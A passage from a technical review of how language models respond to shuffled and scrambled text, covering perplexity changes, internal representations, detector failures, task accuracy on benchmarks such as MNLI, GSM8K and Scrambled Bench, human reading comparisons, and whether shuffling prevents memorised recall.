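| Blocks of three words shuffled within sentences | 16% | 35% |
| Words shuffled inside blocks of three | 14% | 41% |
| Sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| Replaced by still earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

Distant word order can account for most of the benefit of distant context and still have little effect on total loss, which largely reconciles the 84% with the finding that order hardly matters beyond 50 tokens. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, or roughly 0.04 nats per token. Losing 84% of a benefit that size would add about 0.03 nats, which would barely show on a graph of total loss.

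The last row shows that distant context contributes more than information about the general subject. Earlier text from the same document usually has the same topic and style, but it was a poor substitute for the text it replaced.

O'Connor and Andreas also report that some alterations greatly worsen predictions in tests like Khandelwal and colleagues', but remove almost no usable information once a model has trained on text altered the same way. Part of the harm to a model trained only on normal text therefore comes from unfamiliarity, as with the RoBERTa models on MNLI in the previous section.

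These models were small and had contexts of about a thousand tokens at most, while Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, can take 128,000. The 50-token limit describes these older models, and there is no good reason to assume it holds for current ones.

### Perplexity before and after shuffling

*Luminol-AIDetect* gives more recent figures for whole documents. The detector's premise is that shuffling disrupts machine-written text more than human writing. Its developers tested this on a benchmark of eight kinds of text and calculated perplexities with GPT-Neo 2.7B, a fairly small open model. The rise in loss in this table is the average logarithm of the ratio of shuffled to original perplexity, in nats per token.

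| Texts | Machine: mean perplexity | Human: mean perplexity | Machine: rise in loss | Human: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 4.8 → 7.3 | 11.7 → 15.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| News | 4.4 → 66.0 | 13.0 → 16.7 | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| Poetry | 7.3 → 131.3 | 29.9 → 86.7 | 1.92 | 0.32 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 4.9 → 31.8 | 17.0 → 29.3 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

On average, machine text starts with a much lower perplexity and ends with a slightly higher one. The developers attribute this to language models writing one token at a time, without an overall plan.

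A simpler explanation for most of the gap is that, for news and poetry, the procedure mostly shuffled sentences in the human texts but words in the texts by GPT-3, one of the 11 models in the benchmark. This happened because the procedure shuffles words only in one-sentence paragraphs. Nearly all the human texts, even the poems, are stored as single paragraphs. GPT-3's news stories average almost ten paragraphs with barely more than one sentence each, and its poems have a similar layout.

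The abstracts are a fairer comparison because both the human and machine versions tend to have several sentences per paragraph. Their loss rises by nearly the same amount, 0.33 for machine text and 0.28 for human text. When GPT-2 scored them, the rises were 0.36 and 0.22, so there may still be a small real difference.

The human poems show the same effect on a smaller scale. About 8% of them consist of a single sentence, so the procedure shuffled their words. This probably explains why the mean perplexity of human poetry nearly tripled while the median rose only from 26.1 to 29.5.

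Shuffling sentences makes a mild out-of-distribution test. It typically raises a model's loss by about a quarter of a nat per token, while shuffling words can raise it by several times as much.

### Internal states on shuffled text

A model with a high loss on shuffled text may process it much as it processes normal text, or quite differently. To find out which, researchers look at the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates and passes to the next.

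Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They recorded the models' internal states at the last token of each of many thousands of 20-token passages. Each state consists of 4,096 numbers, which don't vary independently. The researchers estimated the states' "intrinsic dimension", which is roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe how one state differs from others close to it.

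On normal text, the intrinsic dimension was on the order of tens. It rose to a peak in the middle layers, usually starting around layer 6 or 7 of 32, and then fell. When the passages came from corpora with shuffled tokens, the dimension stayed low in every layer and the peak largely disappeared. The peak also grew during training and roughly coincided with the layers where the states first became useful for tasks involving grammar and meaning. Cheng and colleagues infer that the peak reflects real linguistic processing, most of which doesn't happen when the text is shuffled.

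Random text is less predictable than normal text but produces simpler states, because a state needs to represent only what the model can extract from the passage. In normal text that includes grammatical roles, topics and likely continuations, while in random text there is little beyond the tokens themselves. Cheng and colleagues shuffled across a whole corpus, which also breaks up topics, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of word order. Shuffling within sentences might preserve more of the peak.

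In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) shuffled words within sentences and tested whether different models still represented the sentences in similar ways. Two models' internal states aren't directly comparable, so Wu and Khosla measured the distance between the states for every pair of sentences within each model, then calculated the rank correlation between the two models' distances. A score of 1 means both models rank the pairs in the same order, from most to least similar.

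The study used 750 sentences and 16 models, from relatives of BERT to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. When both models in a pair received the normal sentences, the average score was 0.47. When one of them received paraphrases instead, the score fell only to 0.44. It fell to 0.22 when that model received the sentences with their words scrambled, and to 0.21 when it received only the content words, such as nouns and verbs, in random order. Scrambling keeps every word while paraphrasing changes many of them, so the score depends on much more than shared vocabulary.

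The effect of scrambling grows through the network's layers. In the first layer, scrambled sentences scored nearly as high as normal ones and higher than paraphrases, which suggests that early states mostly reflect which words are present. In later layers, the paraphrases scored closer to the normal sentences, and the scrambled ones scored further below them.

Wu and Khosla suggest that the models are sensitive to sentence structure and to the combined meaning of words. In another of their tests, one model received "The president advised the doctor" and the other received "The doctor advised the president". The score barely fell, although the swap reversed who advised whom. The drop to 0.22 is therefore probably due more to the text no longer forming sentences than to a change in its meaning.

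The score of 0.22 came from pairs in which only one model received disordered text, so it doesn't show that models respond to such text in unrelated ways. When both models received the same word lists, the score was 0.38. Wu and Khosla caution that scores from different experiments may not be comparable, but the 0.38 suggests that models still have a good deal in common when they process text without sentences.

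### Why some detectors miss shuffled text

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) found in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* that programs for detecting unusual inputs often miss shuffled text, even though shuffling changes a model's internal states so much. They trained RoBERTa to sort HuffPost headlines into seven news categories, then tested eight methods that use the resulting classifier to judge whether a text is the kind it was trained on.

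The shuffled headlines were made by pooling all the words in a category and redistributing them at random, keeping the number of words in each headline the same. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen normal headline higher confidence than a randomly chosen unusual text, so guessing scores 50%.

| Unusual texts | Worst detector | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled headlines, same seven categories | 50.6% | 67.6% |
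| Normal headlines, ten other categories | 58.2% | 80.1% |
| Shuffled headlines, ten other categories | 60.4% | 88.7% |
| Film reviews from IMDB | 76.6% | 99.8% |
| Texts in other languages | 69.3% | 99.6% |

In this group of tests, each of the eight detectors scored lowest on the shuffled headlines from familiar categories, probably because several of the methods rely on the classifier's confidence. Words like "coach" and "season" are enough to make the classifier confident that a headline is about sport. Shuffling within the category keeps those words, so the confidence stays high.

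The best detector compared the model's internal state for a text with its states for the nearest training headlines. Even this detector did poorly on shuffled text, probably because training had shaped those states to separate categories, and word order adds little to that task. Foreign words and film reviews are easy to detect because their vocabulary differs from that of the headlines.

Baran and colleagues conclude that such models still tend to behave like a bag of words in classification. That describes this classifier fairly, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa can't represent word order, because the training task barely required it to. Shuffling also made headlines from unfamiliar categories easier to detect, so it did affect the detectors' scores, though much less than familiar words did.

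RoBERTa is an old model, and none of the eight methods used a language model's next-token perplexity, which should respond strongly to a word shuffle. The *Luminol-AIDetect* data suggest that perplexity would still be an unreliable way to detect a sentence shuffle. Human news articles had a mean perplexity of 13.0 (standard deviation 3.2) before shuffling and 16.7 (standard deviation 3.8) after. If both sets were normally distributed, a shuffled article would have a higher perplexity than a random unshuffled one about 77% of the time. For books the figure would be only 63%. Ordinary texts vary so much in perplexity that a rise of a few points is hard to recognise without the original.

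A detector can recognise shuffled text as out of distribution only if it is sensitive to the structure that the shuffle removed. A detector built around a topic classifier, for example, usually isn't sensitive to word order.

### Perplexity as a scale of shift

Researchers often want to know how far a text is from the training data, which yes-or-no detection doesn't measure. Haller and colleagues used perplexity to compare different alterations on one scale: typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation, and word order that imitates the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have").

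The study tested whether a model's internal distinction between true and false statements survives such changes. For each alteration, the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones. With Llama 3.1 8B and simple factual statements, the classifier reached an AUROC of at least 96% on the original wording, but it did worse as perplexity rose. For typos, punctuation and Yoda's word order, performance fell roughly in proportion to the increase in perplexity.

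This is encouraging for shuffled text because Yoda's word order, a mild reordering, fell on the same line as the typos. But translation into French or Spanish did more damage than the other changes without measurably raising perplexity. Negation affected neither measure in the main test. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable guide to some kinds of shift but not to others.

Random shuffling adds a problem that Haller and colleagues didn't face, because the random order itself contributes to perplexity, however familiar the model is with such text. Perplexity can also be too low, since shuffling sentences barely changes it and a scrambled passage that a model had memorised might look ordinary.

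Suresh and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the size of the shift themselves, as the percentage of words given one typo each. Their small model trained on typo-free stories treats every character as a separate token, so a typo can't change how the text splits into tokens.

Suresh and colleagues measured the effect of typos with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each of the language model's internal states as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, here 4,096. The number of different features active in a text rose almost linearly with the typo rate, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The researchers interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from the damaged text.

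This can be consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding of lower-dimensional states on shuffled text, because the two studies measure different things. The autoencoder measure is the number of features that appear within one text, while intrinsic dimension describes how states vary between texts. Damaged texts could each activate many features and still differ from one another in only a few ways. Typos also leave most of the sentence structure intact, unlike a corpus shuffle.

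Performance need not fall in proportion to the typo rate. On MMLU, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words had typos, but only to 68.8% when 75% did. More than half of the total drop had therefore occurred by the 5% rate. Evenly spaced typo rates would have missed most of that early drop, so a test should include several mild levels of corruption.

The same approach works for shuffling, where the scale can be the share of scrambled words, the window size or the θ of a Mallows shuffle. A tester who records perplexity as a result at each setting can compare even models that assign very different perplexities to the same text.

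## Task accuracy when the input is shuffled

A model can have a high loss on shuffled text and still answer questions about it correctly. Researchers found this in 2020 and 2021 by shuffling words, though one of the best-known results is easy to misread. Later studies mostly scramble letters, and the strongest models still perform surprisingly well.

### The best of 100 orders

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha and colleagues tested models on MNLI, where the model must label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa-large labelled 90.6% of the original items correctly. They then shuffled the words of both sentences in several ways, and for 98.7% of the items the model labelled at least one shuffled version correctly.

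Sinha and colleagues gave the model 100 different orders of each item, and it gave the right label at least once for 98.7% of items. Shuffling didn't make the model more accurate; one right label in 100 tries is a very low bar. A program that picked one of the three labels at random each time would miss all 100 tries with probability $(2/3)^{100}$, or about 1 in 400 quadrillion, so it would almost certainly score 100%.

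Average accuracy over random orders is the more natural measure, and the published figures are enough to estimate it. For items that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in their original order, it gave the right label on 70.7% of the shuffled orders. For items that it had originally got wrong but solved in at least one order, the figure was 38.3%. These items are roughly the 8.1% by which the headline figure rose, so the average is

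$$0.906 \times 0.707 + 0.081 \times 0.383 \approx 0.67$$

Accuracy therefore fell from about 91% to about 67%. The same calculation also works for the test sets ANLI, which people wrote to fool models like these, and OCNLI, which is in Chinese.

| Test set | Original order | Right in at least one of 100 orders | Average over orders (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.6% | 98.7% | 67% |
| OCNLI | 78.4% | 98.8% | 64% |
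| ANLI, first round | 45.6% | 89.7% | 30–33% |

On ANLI, the best-case score is nearly double the original accuracy, but the average score is no better than guessing. Testers also can't use the best case to improve a model, because they have to know the right label to pick the shuffled order that produces it.

The rise to 98.7% is evidence that RoBERTa responds to word order. A pure bag-of-words model would give the same label to every ordering of an item, so its best-case score would equal its original accuracy. InferSent, an older model, came closer to this behavior, keeping the right label on 84.2% of orderings, compared with 70.7% for RoBERTa.

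RoBERTa was more likely to give the right label when shuffling kept more of the original word pairs, but its accuracy was still about 66% when the fewest pairs remained. It also did better when words were near the parts of speech that usually surround them, such as an adjective near a noun. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model partly reconstructs the original sentence from what it has learned about each word's usual neighbours.

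Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled items, and describe their scores of 58% and 38% as much worse than RoBERTa's. The comparison is unfair because the test included only shuffled items that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, which guaranteed the model a score of 100%. RoBERTa had labelled half of the items correctly in their original order and the other half incorrectly. When such items are shuffled at random, its average accuracy is 70.7% for the first group and 38.3% for the second. These averages imply an overall score of about 55%, close to that of the better expert.

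### Which tasks need word order

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) compared six tasks from GLUE. They used three models from the BERT family and kept only items that the model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of each answer. Accuracy was therefore 100% before any changes, and guessing would give 50%. They then changed one sentence in each item. The results for random shuffles are averages over ten runs.

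| Task | Words shuffled | Blocks of three words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
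| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

Outside the grammar task, between 75% and 90% of the correct answers stayed correct when all the words were shuffled. These percentages overstate how much ability remained, because a model that guessed would still get half of those answers right. On RTE, shuffling removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

The noun swaps are more revealing than the random shuffles because they usually change a question's meaning. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" A question that matched its partner before the swap should usually no longer match it. Yet the models kept their original answer for 86.9% of the question pairs. Even if all the changed answers had been "same", the models would still have kept 74% of their "same" answers,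 many of which were now wrong.

Pham and colleagues looked for the clues the models were using. In film reviews, the tone of a single important word predicts the label at least 60% of the time. In tasks with two texts, parts of the network match words that occur in both, regardless of position. They also gave RoBERTa extra training designed to increase its use of word order, and its scores on normal text improved for most of the tasks. Word order was therefore useful for these tasks, even though the models could get most answers without it.

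Taware and colleagues found a similar figure for film reviews. When they shuffled the words, BERT gave the same answer for 83.0% of the reviews it had originally labelled correctly. On TREC-6, where the task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a place or a number, the figure was 66.5%. Two simpler networks without pretraining kept 86% to 94% of their correct answers across the two tasks. BERT was therefore more sensitive to word order as well as more accurate, although its confidence usually stayed high on the shuffled sentences.

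Clouâtre and colleagues asked whether models depend more on local or global order. They made 50 versions of the GLUE test data by moving words, pieces of words or characters, then compared each model's scores with chrF-2 (how many pairs of neighbouring characters remain) and the index displacement count (how far characters move). Scores closely followed chrF-2 for every model they tested, but were only weakly related to the distance moved.

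This helps to explain why shuffling words seemed to affect models so little. Shuffling moves characters a long way but leaves most character pairs intact, so the damage measured by chrF-2 is slight. Because damaging character pairs also breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, which could account for the relationship, Clouâtre and colleagues included models that read individual characters, and found the same relationship. However, chrF-2 combines spelling with the order of neighbouring words, and word shuffles barely change it, so the result probably reflects the importance of spelling more than that of local word order.

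### The labelling problem

Most of these studies kept the original labels after shuffling, but those labels may no longer be right. A positive film review usually stays positive when its words are shuffled, but a grammatical sentence usually becomes ungrammatical. On the CoLA task, the models correctly classified nearly every shuffled sentence as ungrammatical. They scored about 50% only because half of the original sentences were grammatical and kept that label after shuffling.

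Inference between sentences is a harder case. Suppose the first sentence is "The cat sat on the mat" and the second is either the same sentence, which follows from the first, or "The mat sat on the cat", which does not. Shuffling could turn either version of the second sentence into "cat the on mat sat the". A model that receives this string can't tell which label the tester kept, so it can't be right in both cases. Accuracy on shuffled text can therefore have a ceiling below 100%, just as loss has a floor above zero.

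Sinha and colleagues call the inference task "technically undefined" for shuffled text, because a string without grammar can't be true or false. They suggest that a model might always answer "neither", spread its probability evenly over the labels, or treat the words as if they were still in order. Pham and colleagues would prefer a model to reject shuffled input where an answer like "not the same question" allows it, and otherwise to do no better than chance.

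Rejecting shuffled input suits an automatic marker of grammar exercises but not the banking chatbot described earlier. A test that keeps the original labels counts rejection as an error, so it is suitable only for applications like the chatbot.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, trained models to recognise shuffled text by adding shuffled copies of training items with the new label "invalid", in equal number to the normal items. On most tasks, the models then marked at least 92% of shuffled test items as invalid, and no more than about 3% of normal ones. BERT also became less likely to label one sentence as following from another just because it repeats a run of words from the other. On items where such a sentence does not follow, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1%.

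Taware and colleagues found that BERT recognised 98.0% of shuffled film reviews, while a network without pretraining recognised only 33.1%. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled items. Its best-of-100 score on MNLI then fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal text.

All three results suggest that the original models ignored word order largely because they didn't need it to do well in training. A model that can only answer "positive" or "negative" has no way to indicate that a sentence is scrambled, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model failed to detect the shuffle.

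The most reliable solution is to have people relabel the shuffled items and drop any they disagree on. This takes more work than reusing the old labels, but it makes a wrong answer much easier to interpret.

### Scrambled Bench

Scrambling the letters within words avoids much of the labelling problem, because the words stay in order and a reader can usually work out what they were, though a few remain ambiguous (see the section on text measurements). In 2023, Cao and colleagues used this idea to build Scrambled Bench, which consists of the restoration and question-answering tests described earlier, at several levels of scrambling. At the most severe level, where every letter of every word may move, one sentence begins "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", for "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". The capitals move with their letters, so they still show which letter each name began with.

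In the restoration test, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, removed more than 95% of the edit distance that scrambling had created, even at this level. This percentage is called the recovery rate. The other models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 70B, came close when the first and last letters stayed in place but fell well behind as more letters moved. GPT-4's recovery rate was slightly lower when only 20% of the words were scrambled, probably because there was less scrambling to undo, so each mistake lowered the rate more.

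In question answering, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the benefit of the clean passage under the most severe scrambling. This score may be lower than the recovery rate because news questions often ask about names, and an unfamiliar name is hard to restore from its scrambled letters.

Cao and colleagues also scrambled multiple-choice maths problems and gave the models worked examples to follow. When every word of the problem was scrambled, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's ability might come from training on text full of errors, training to repair damaged text, or the model's size, but they had no access to the model and could not test these ideas.

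### Severity and reasoning

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a revised version of the study that supplied the single-character token results in the section on building test sets. They scrambled problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but left numbers and one- and two-letter words unchanged. In the table, "reasoning" means that the model works through the problem at length before answering, in a mode the user can switch on or off.

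| Model | No scrambling | 30% of words | 70% of words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.3% | 87.5% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 94.4% | 91.9% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 85.7% | 76.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4% | 91.8% | 88.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6% | 81.5% | 61.2% | 38.4% |
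| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 79.8% | 57.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 0.8% |

Models with nearly the same accuracy on clean problems differ widely on scrambled ones. When every eligible word is scrambled, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning loses four points, while Llama 3.1 70B loses 58. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models generally do better.

At the milder settings, reasoning improves accuracy for every model that offers it. When all words are scrambled, it still helps DeepSeek-V3.1 but lowers Qwen3-235B's accuracy by nearly 14 points. Zhuo and colleagues don't explain this drop. Long attempts to decode the text might have used up the space allowed for an answer, or led the model to abandon a correct first reading.

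The researchers tested several possible explanations for the models' success, including that models are used to words splitting into odd tokens. When they cut each word of a clean problem at a random point, so that "apple" might reach the model as "app", "l" and "e", Qwen3-30B scored 93.5% instead of 94.1%. Llama 3.1 70B also did almost as well with cut words as with normal ones, but it did badly on scrambled ones. Coping with odd tokens is therefore necessary for solving scrambled problems, but far from sufficient.

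Another possibility is that models first write out a clean version of the problem. Qwen3-30B did this for nearly every scrambled problem, with reasoning mode off and no instruction to do so. When all words were scrambled, it produced a correct version 48% of the time. It solved 63% of the problems it rewrote correctly, but only 17% of those it rewrote with mistakes. The 63% is puzzlingly low, since the model solves 94% of clean problems. The researchers used Qwen3-30B itself to judge the rewritten versions, and it may have passed some that contained errors.

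The researchers then told the model either to rewrite the problem or not to.

| Words scrambled | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |

Rewriting raises accuracy by up to about nine points, but the model keeps most of its ability without it. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model recovers individual words internally and that writing them out mainly helps it understand the problem as a whole. The table supports the claim about internal recovery better than the claim about understanding, because telling the model to rewrite gave no advantage over telling it not to when all words were scrambled.

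They also suggest that rotary position embedding, the method these models use to encode position, makes this recovery easier. It treats nearby positions as similar, so the network can handle the letters of a word as a group whatever their order. They didn't test this directly. Llama 3.1 uses the same method and still does far worse than DeepSeek-V3.1, so the method can't be the main reason for the differences between models.

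A comparison with typos shows that accuracy depends heavily on keeping a word's letters. When the researchers put four errors in every eligible word, including a deleted letter and a substituted one, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning scored only 16.0%. Unlike scrambling, typos can permanently remove letters.

### Letters, words and reversed spelling

Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Scramble*, applied letter, word and sentence shuffles to the same tasks and models. These are some of their results on GSM8K:

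| Change to the problem | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 97.0% | 87.8% |
| Inner letters shuffled | 89.8% | 88.0% | 78.3% |
| All letters of each word shuffled | 82.7% | 51.3% | 36.0% |
| Letters of each word reversed | 68.3% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| All words shuffled | 56.3% | 54.3% | 39.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 82.8% | 89.3% | 77.4% |

For GPT-4o, shuffling the words does much more harm than shuffling all the letters within them. Clouâtre and colleagues' finding that damage to neighbouring characters matters most doesn't hold for this model and task. GPT-4o can repair most of the spelling, but once the words are out of order, it may be impossible to tell, for example, who had five apples and who had three. The answers to some of those problems probably can't be recovered, so the 56.3% partly reflects the labelling problem again.

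Reversed spelling, like the reversible shuffles described earlier, adds no randomness and destroys no information. Yet Llama 3.1 70B scored only 3.6% on it, far below its score on randomly shuffled letters. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how much information a shuffle removes.

Accuracy on shuffled text depends as much on the task as on the type of shuffle. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with a passage for each, GPT-4o scored 91.3% on normal text, 91.3% with all letters shuffled and 92.0% with all words shuffled. Yu and colleagues call such improvements misleadingly optimistic and suggest that models pick out useful fragments from the scrambled text. The model may also have known many of the answers already. Testing it with the passage removed, or with random letters as in Scrambled Bench, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

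### Four characters out of order

Sentence restoration is hard to score because several orders can be correct. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this problem with OrderProbe, a set of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each has one conventional order, and the researchers removed expressions whose characters could form another. For example, the Chinese expression *qing guo qing cheng*, literally "topple state, topple city", describes a woman of extraordinary beauty. The model receives the characters in one of the 23 other arrangements and has to restore the original order and briefly explain the expression's meaning.

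The researchers tested twelve models, using the commercial ones between October 2025 and January 2026. The models answered directly in one condition and wrote one line of reasoning before answering in the other.

| Model | Direct answer | One line of reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.1% | 62.2% |
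| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 15.8% | 12.6% |

Guessing among the possible orders would give about 4% accuracy. Most models score well above that, but their scores are low compared with GPT-4's results on scrambled English. The main reason is probably that the rest of a sentence helps a model identify a scrambled word, while these expressions have no surrounding text.

Many wrong answers were reasonable. Of the wrong direct answers, 12.8% were related expressions and 31.5% were literal combinations of the characters. A model could also explain an expression's meaning correctly but put its characters in the wrong order. Kang and colleagues conclude that a model can understand an expression without being able to reconstruct it.

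The direct scores are hard to treat as a limit on ability, because one line of reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20.1% to 62.2%. The model evidently knew many of the expressions it had failed to restore when answering directly. The instructions allowed only one line, so models that reason at length might improve further.

Recovery also varied widely by writing system, averaging 25.2% for simplified Chinese, 20.3% for traditional Chinese, 19.7% for Japanese and 5.7% for Korean. A Chinese character usually has its own meaning, which gives a clue to its place, while a Korean syllable block mostly represents sound. Familiarity helps too, as the models did better on common expressions. But they still failed on many common ones, and did only slightly worse on invented expressions than on real ones, so recall of known expressions can't explain the whole result.

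### Human readers

A popular claim is that people can easily read scrambled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The claim spread in a 2003 email that credited research at Cambridge University. The closest real source is a 1976 doctoral thesis by Graham Rawlinson at the University of Nottingham, on letter position and word recognition. Cao and colleagues call the claim an internet meme without specific scientific backing, though they accept that people can recognise scrambled common words to some extent.

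Reading text with swapped letters takes extra effort. In 2006 the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read such sentences. Reading speed fell by about 11% when the swaps were inside words, 26% at the ends and 36% at the beginnings. Readers also paused on the text more often and for longer.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models, whose accuracy usually fell more when the beginnings of words were scrambled than when the ends were. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.8% with scrambled beginnings and 76.0% with scrambled endings. The paper also compares the extra time that people need with the extra tokens that models process. Scrambling increased the number of tokens in GPT-3.5-turbo's input by 46.5%. The comparison is weak because the extra tokens come from the tokeniser, which splits unfamiliar words into more pieces before the model processes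 them.

People probably do worse than the best models when every letter can move, but there is little evidence. Zhuo and colleagues describe such text as almost unreadable for people but did not test this. With enough time, a person can solve many of the words as anagrams, so the comparison would depend heavily on the time allowed. In tests on OrderProbe, people restored between 46.5% and 88.6% of the expressions, depending on the writing system. These rates are well above the models' averages, though DeepSeek-V3.2 with a line of reasoning falls within the same range.

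Clouâtre and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people coped well with sentences whose words had been reordered, if local order was roughly preserved. Models likewise do better when larger blocks of words stay together, but this doesn't mean that people and models use the same process.

### What a correct answer is evidence of

If a model restores a scrambled maths problem before solving it, its score is evidence that it can repair text and solve ordinary maths problems. The score is much weaker evidence that the model can reason directly with disordered text, or that it could handle other unfamiliar input that it can't convert into a familiar form.

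A model that can restore shuffled text can still fail to solve problems written in it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo restored maths problems with all letters shuffled with 72.8% accuracy, but solved only 32.8% of such problems when asked for the answer. It solved 77.0% of the clean problems, so it apparently failed to use its ability to restore text without being asked. A low score on a scrambled task may therefore reflect a failure to choose the right strategy rather than an inability to read the words. Scrambled Bench helps to distinguish the two by testing restoration separately.

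The distinction matters more for models that reason before they answer, because they can use that reasoning to restore the text first. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable and may well score higher on scrambled problems, but the gain could come entirely from better restoration. Telling a model not to write out the clean text is a partial control, since it can still recover the words internally.

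When the words are shuffled, a model may also get the right answer from general knowledge, as in the earlier example of the cat and the mat. A tester can check for this by shuffling some sentences that describe unlikely events, such as a mat on top of a cat, and seeing whether the model still answers with the likely version.

Another useful test is to delete the shuffled text and see whether the model needed it. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that shuffling the opening sentence had little effect on accuracy on SWAG, a test in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a scene. But a model trained on SWAG could choose correctly 60% of the time without seeing the opening sentence. Much of the apparent robustness to shuffling came from items that could be answered without that sentence.

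## Whether shuffling avoids memorised content

A model can also get a test item right because the item was in its training data. Shuffling the item into a new random order is a simple way to stop word-for-word recall from helping, because the model can't have memorised an order that has never been published. Memory can still raise the score in other ways.

### The odds for a 20-word sentence

Twenty different words have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders. SlimPajama, a public training corpus, has 627 billion tokens. Even if a different order of these twenty words began at every token, the corpus would contain only about one in four million of the possible orders.

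A shuffled sentence could still contain a piece of the original long enough to trigger recall. To find the odds of that, treat a run of $k$ neighbouring words as if they were glued together. A sentence of $n$ different words then has $n-k+1$ units, which can appear in $(n-k+1)!$ orders out of $n!$. The original also has $n-k+1$ runs of that length, so the average number that survive a uniform shuffle is

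$$(n-k+1)\,\frac{(n-k+1)!}{n!}$$

| Length of run | Average number surviving in a 20-word sentence |
|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.95 |
| 3 words | 0.047 (about 1 per 21 sentences) |
| 4 words | 0.0025 (about 1 per 400 sentences) |
| 5 words | 0.00014 (about 1 per 7,000 sentences) |
| 8 words | 0.00000003 (about 1 per 30 million sentences) |

The chance that any eight-word run survives shuffling is therefore about 3 in 100 million. Across a test set of 10,000 such sentences, it is about 1 in 3,000.

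Eight words is a sensible length to check because developers use similar lengths when they look for test items in training data. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) lists several of their rules. For PaLM, Google dropped a test item if at least 70% of its eight-word runs overlapped with the training data. For Llama 2, Meta used runs of ten tokens. Neither check would flag a fully shuffled sentence, even if the original was in the training data.

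These odds apply only to a full word shuffle. Shuffling whole sentences keeps the word order within each sentence, so it gives almost no protection against word-for-word recall. Shuffling the characters within each word makes the tokens unfamiliar but keeps the words in order, so a model that repairs the spelling recovers the original wording.

### Remembering the wording, the source or the answer

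Here is the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* in random order:

> very Drive that normal Mrs. were thank four proud of say Dursley much and perfectly you Privet to Mr. they number were

No word in the shuffled sentence follows the same word it followed in the book, so a model can't simply continue the sentence from memory. But "Dursley" and "Privet" rarely occur together outside writing about Harry Potter, and a model trained on such writing can probably identify the source. It could then answer questions about the sentence using memorised content from the book, without interpreting the shuffled words. Replacing the names would make the source harder to recognise, though "proud", "perfectly" and "normal" might still be enough to identify it.

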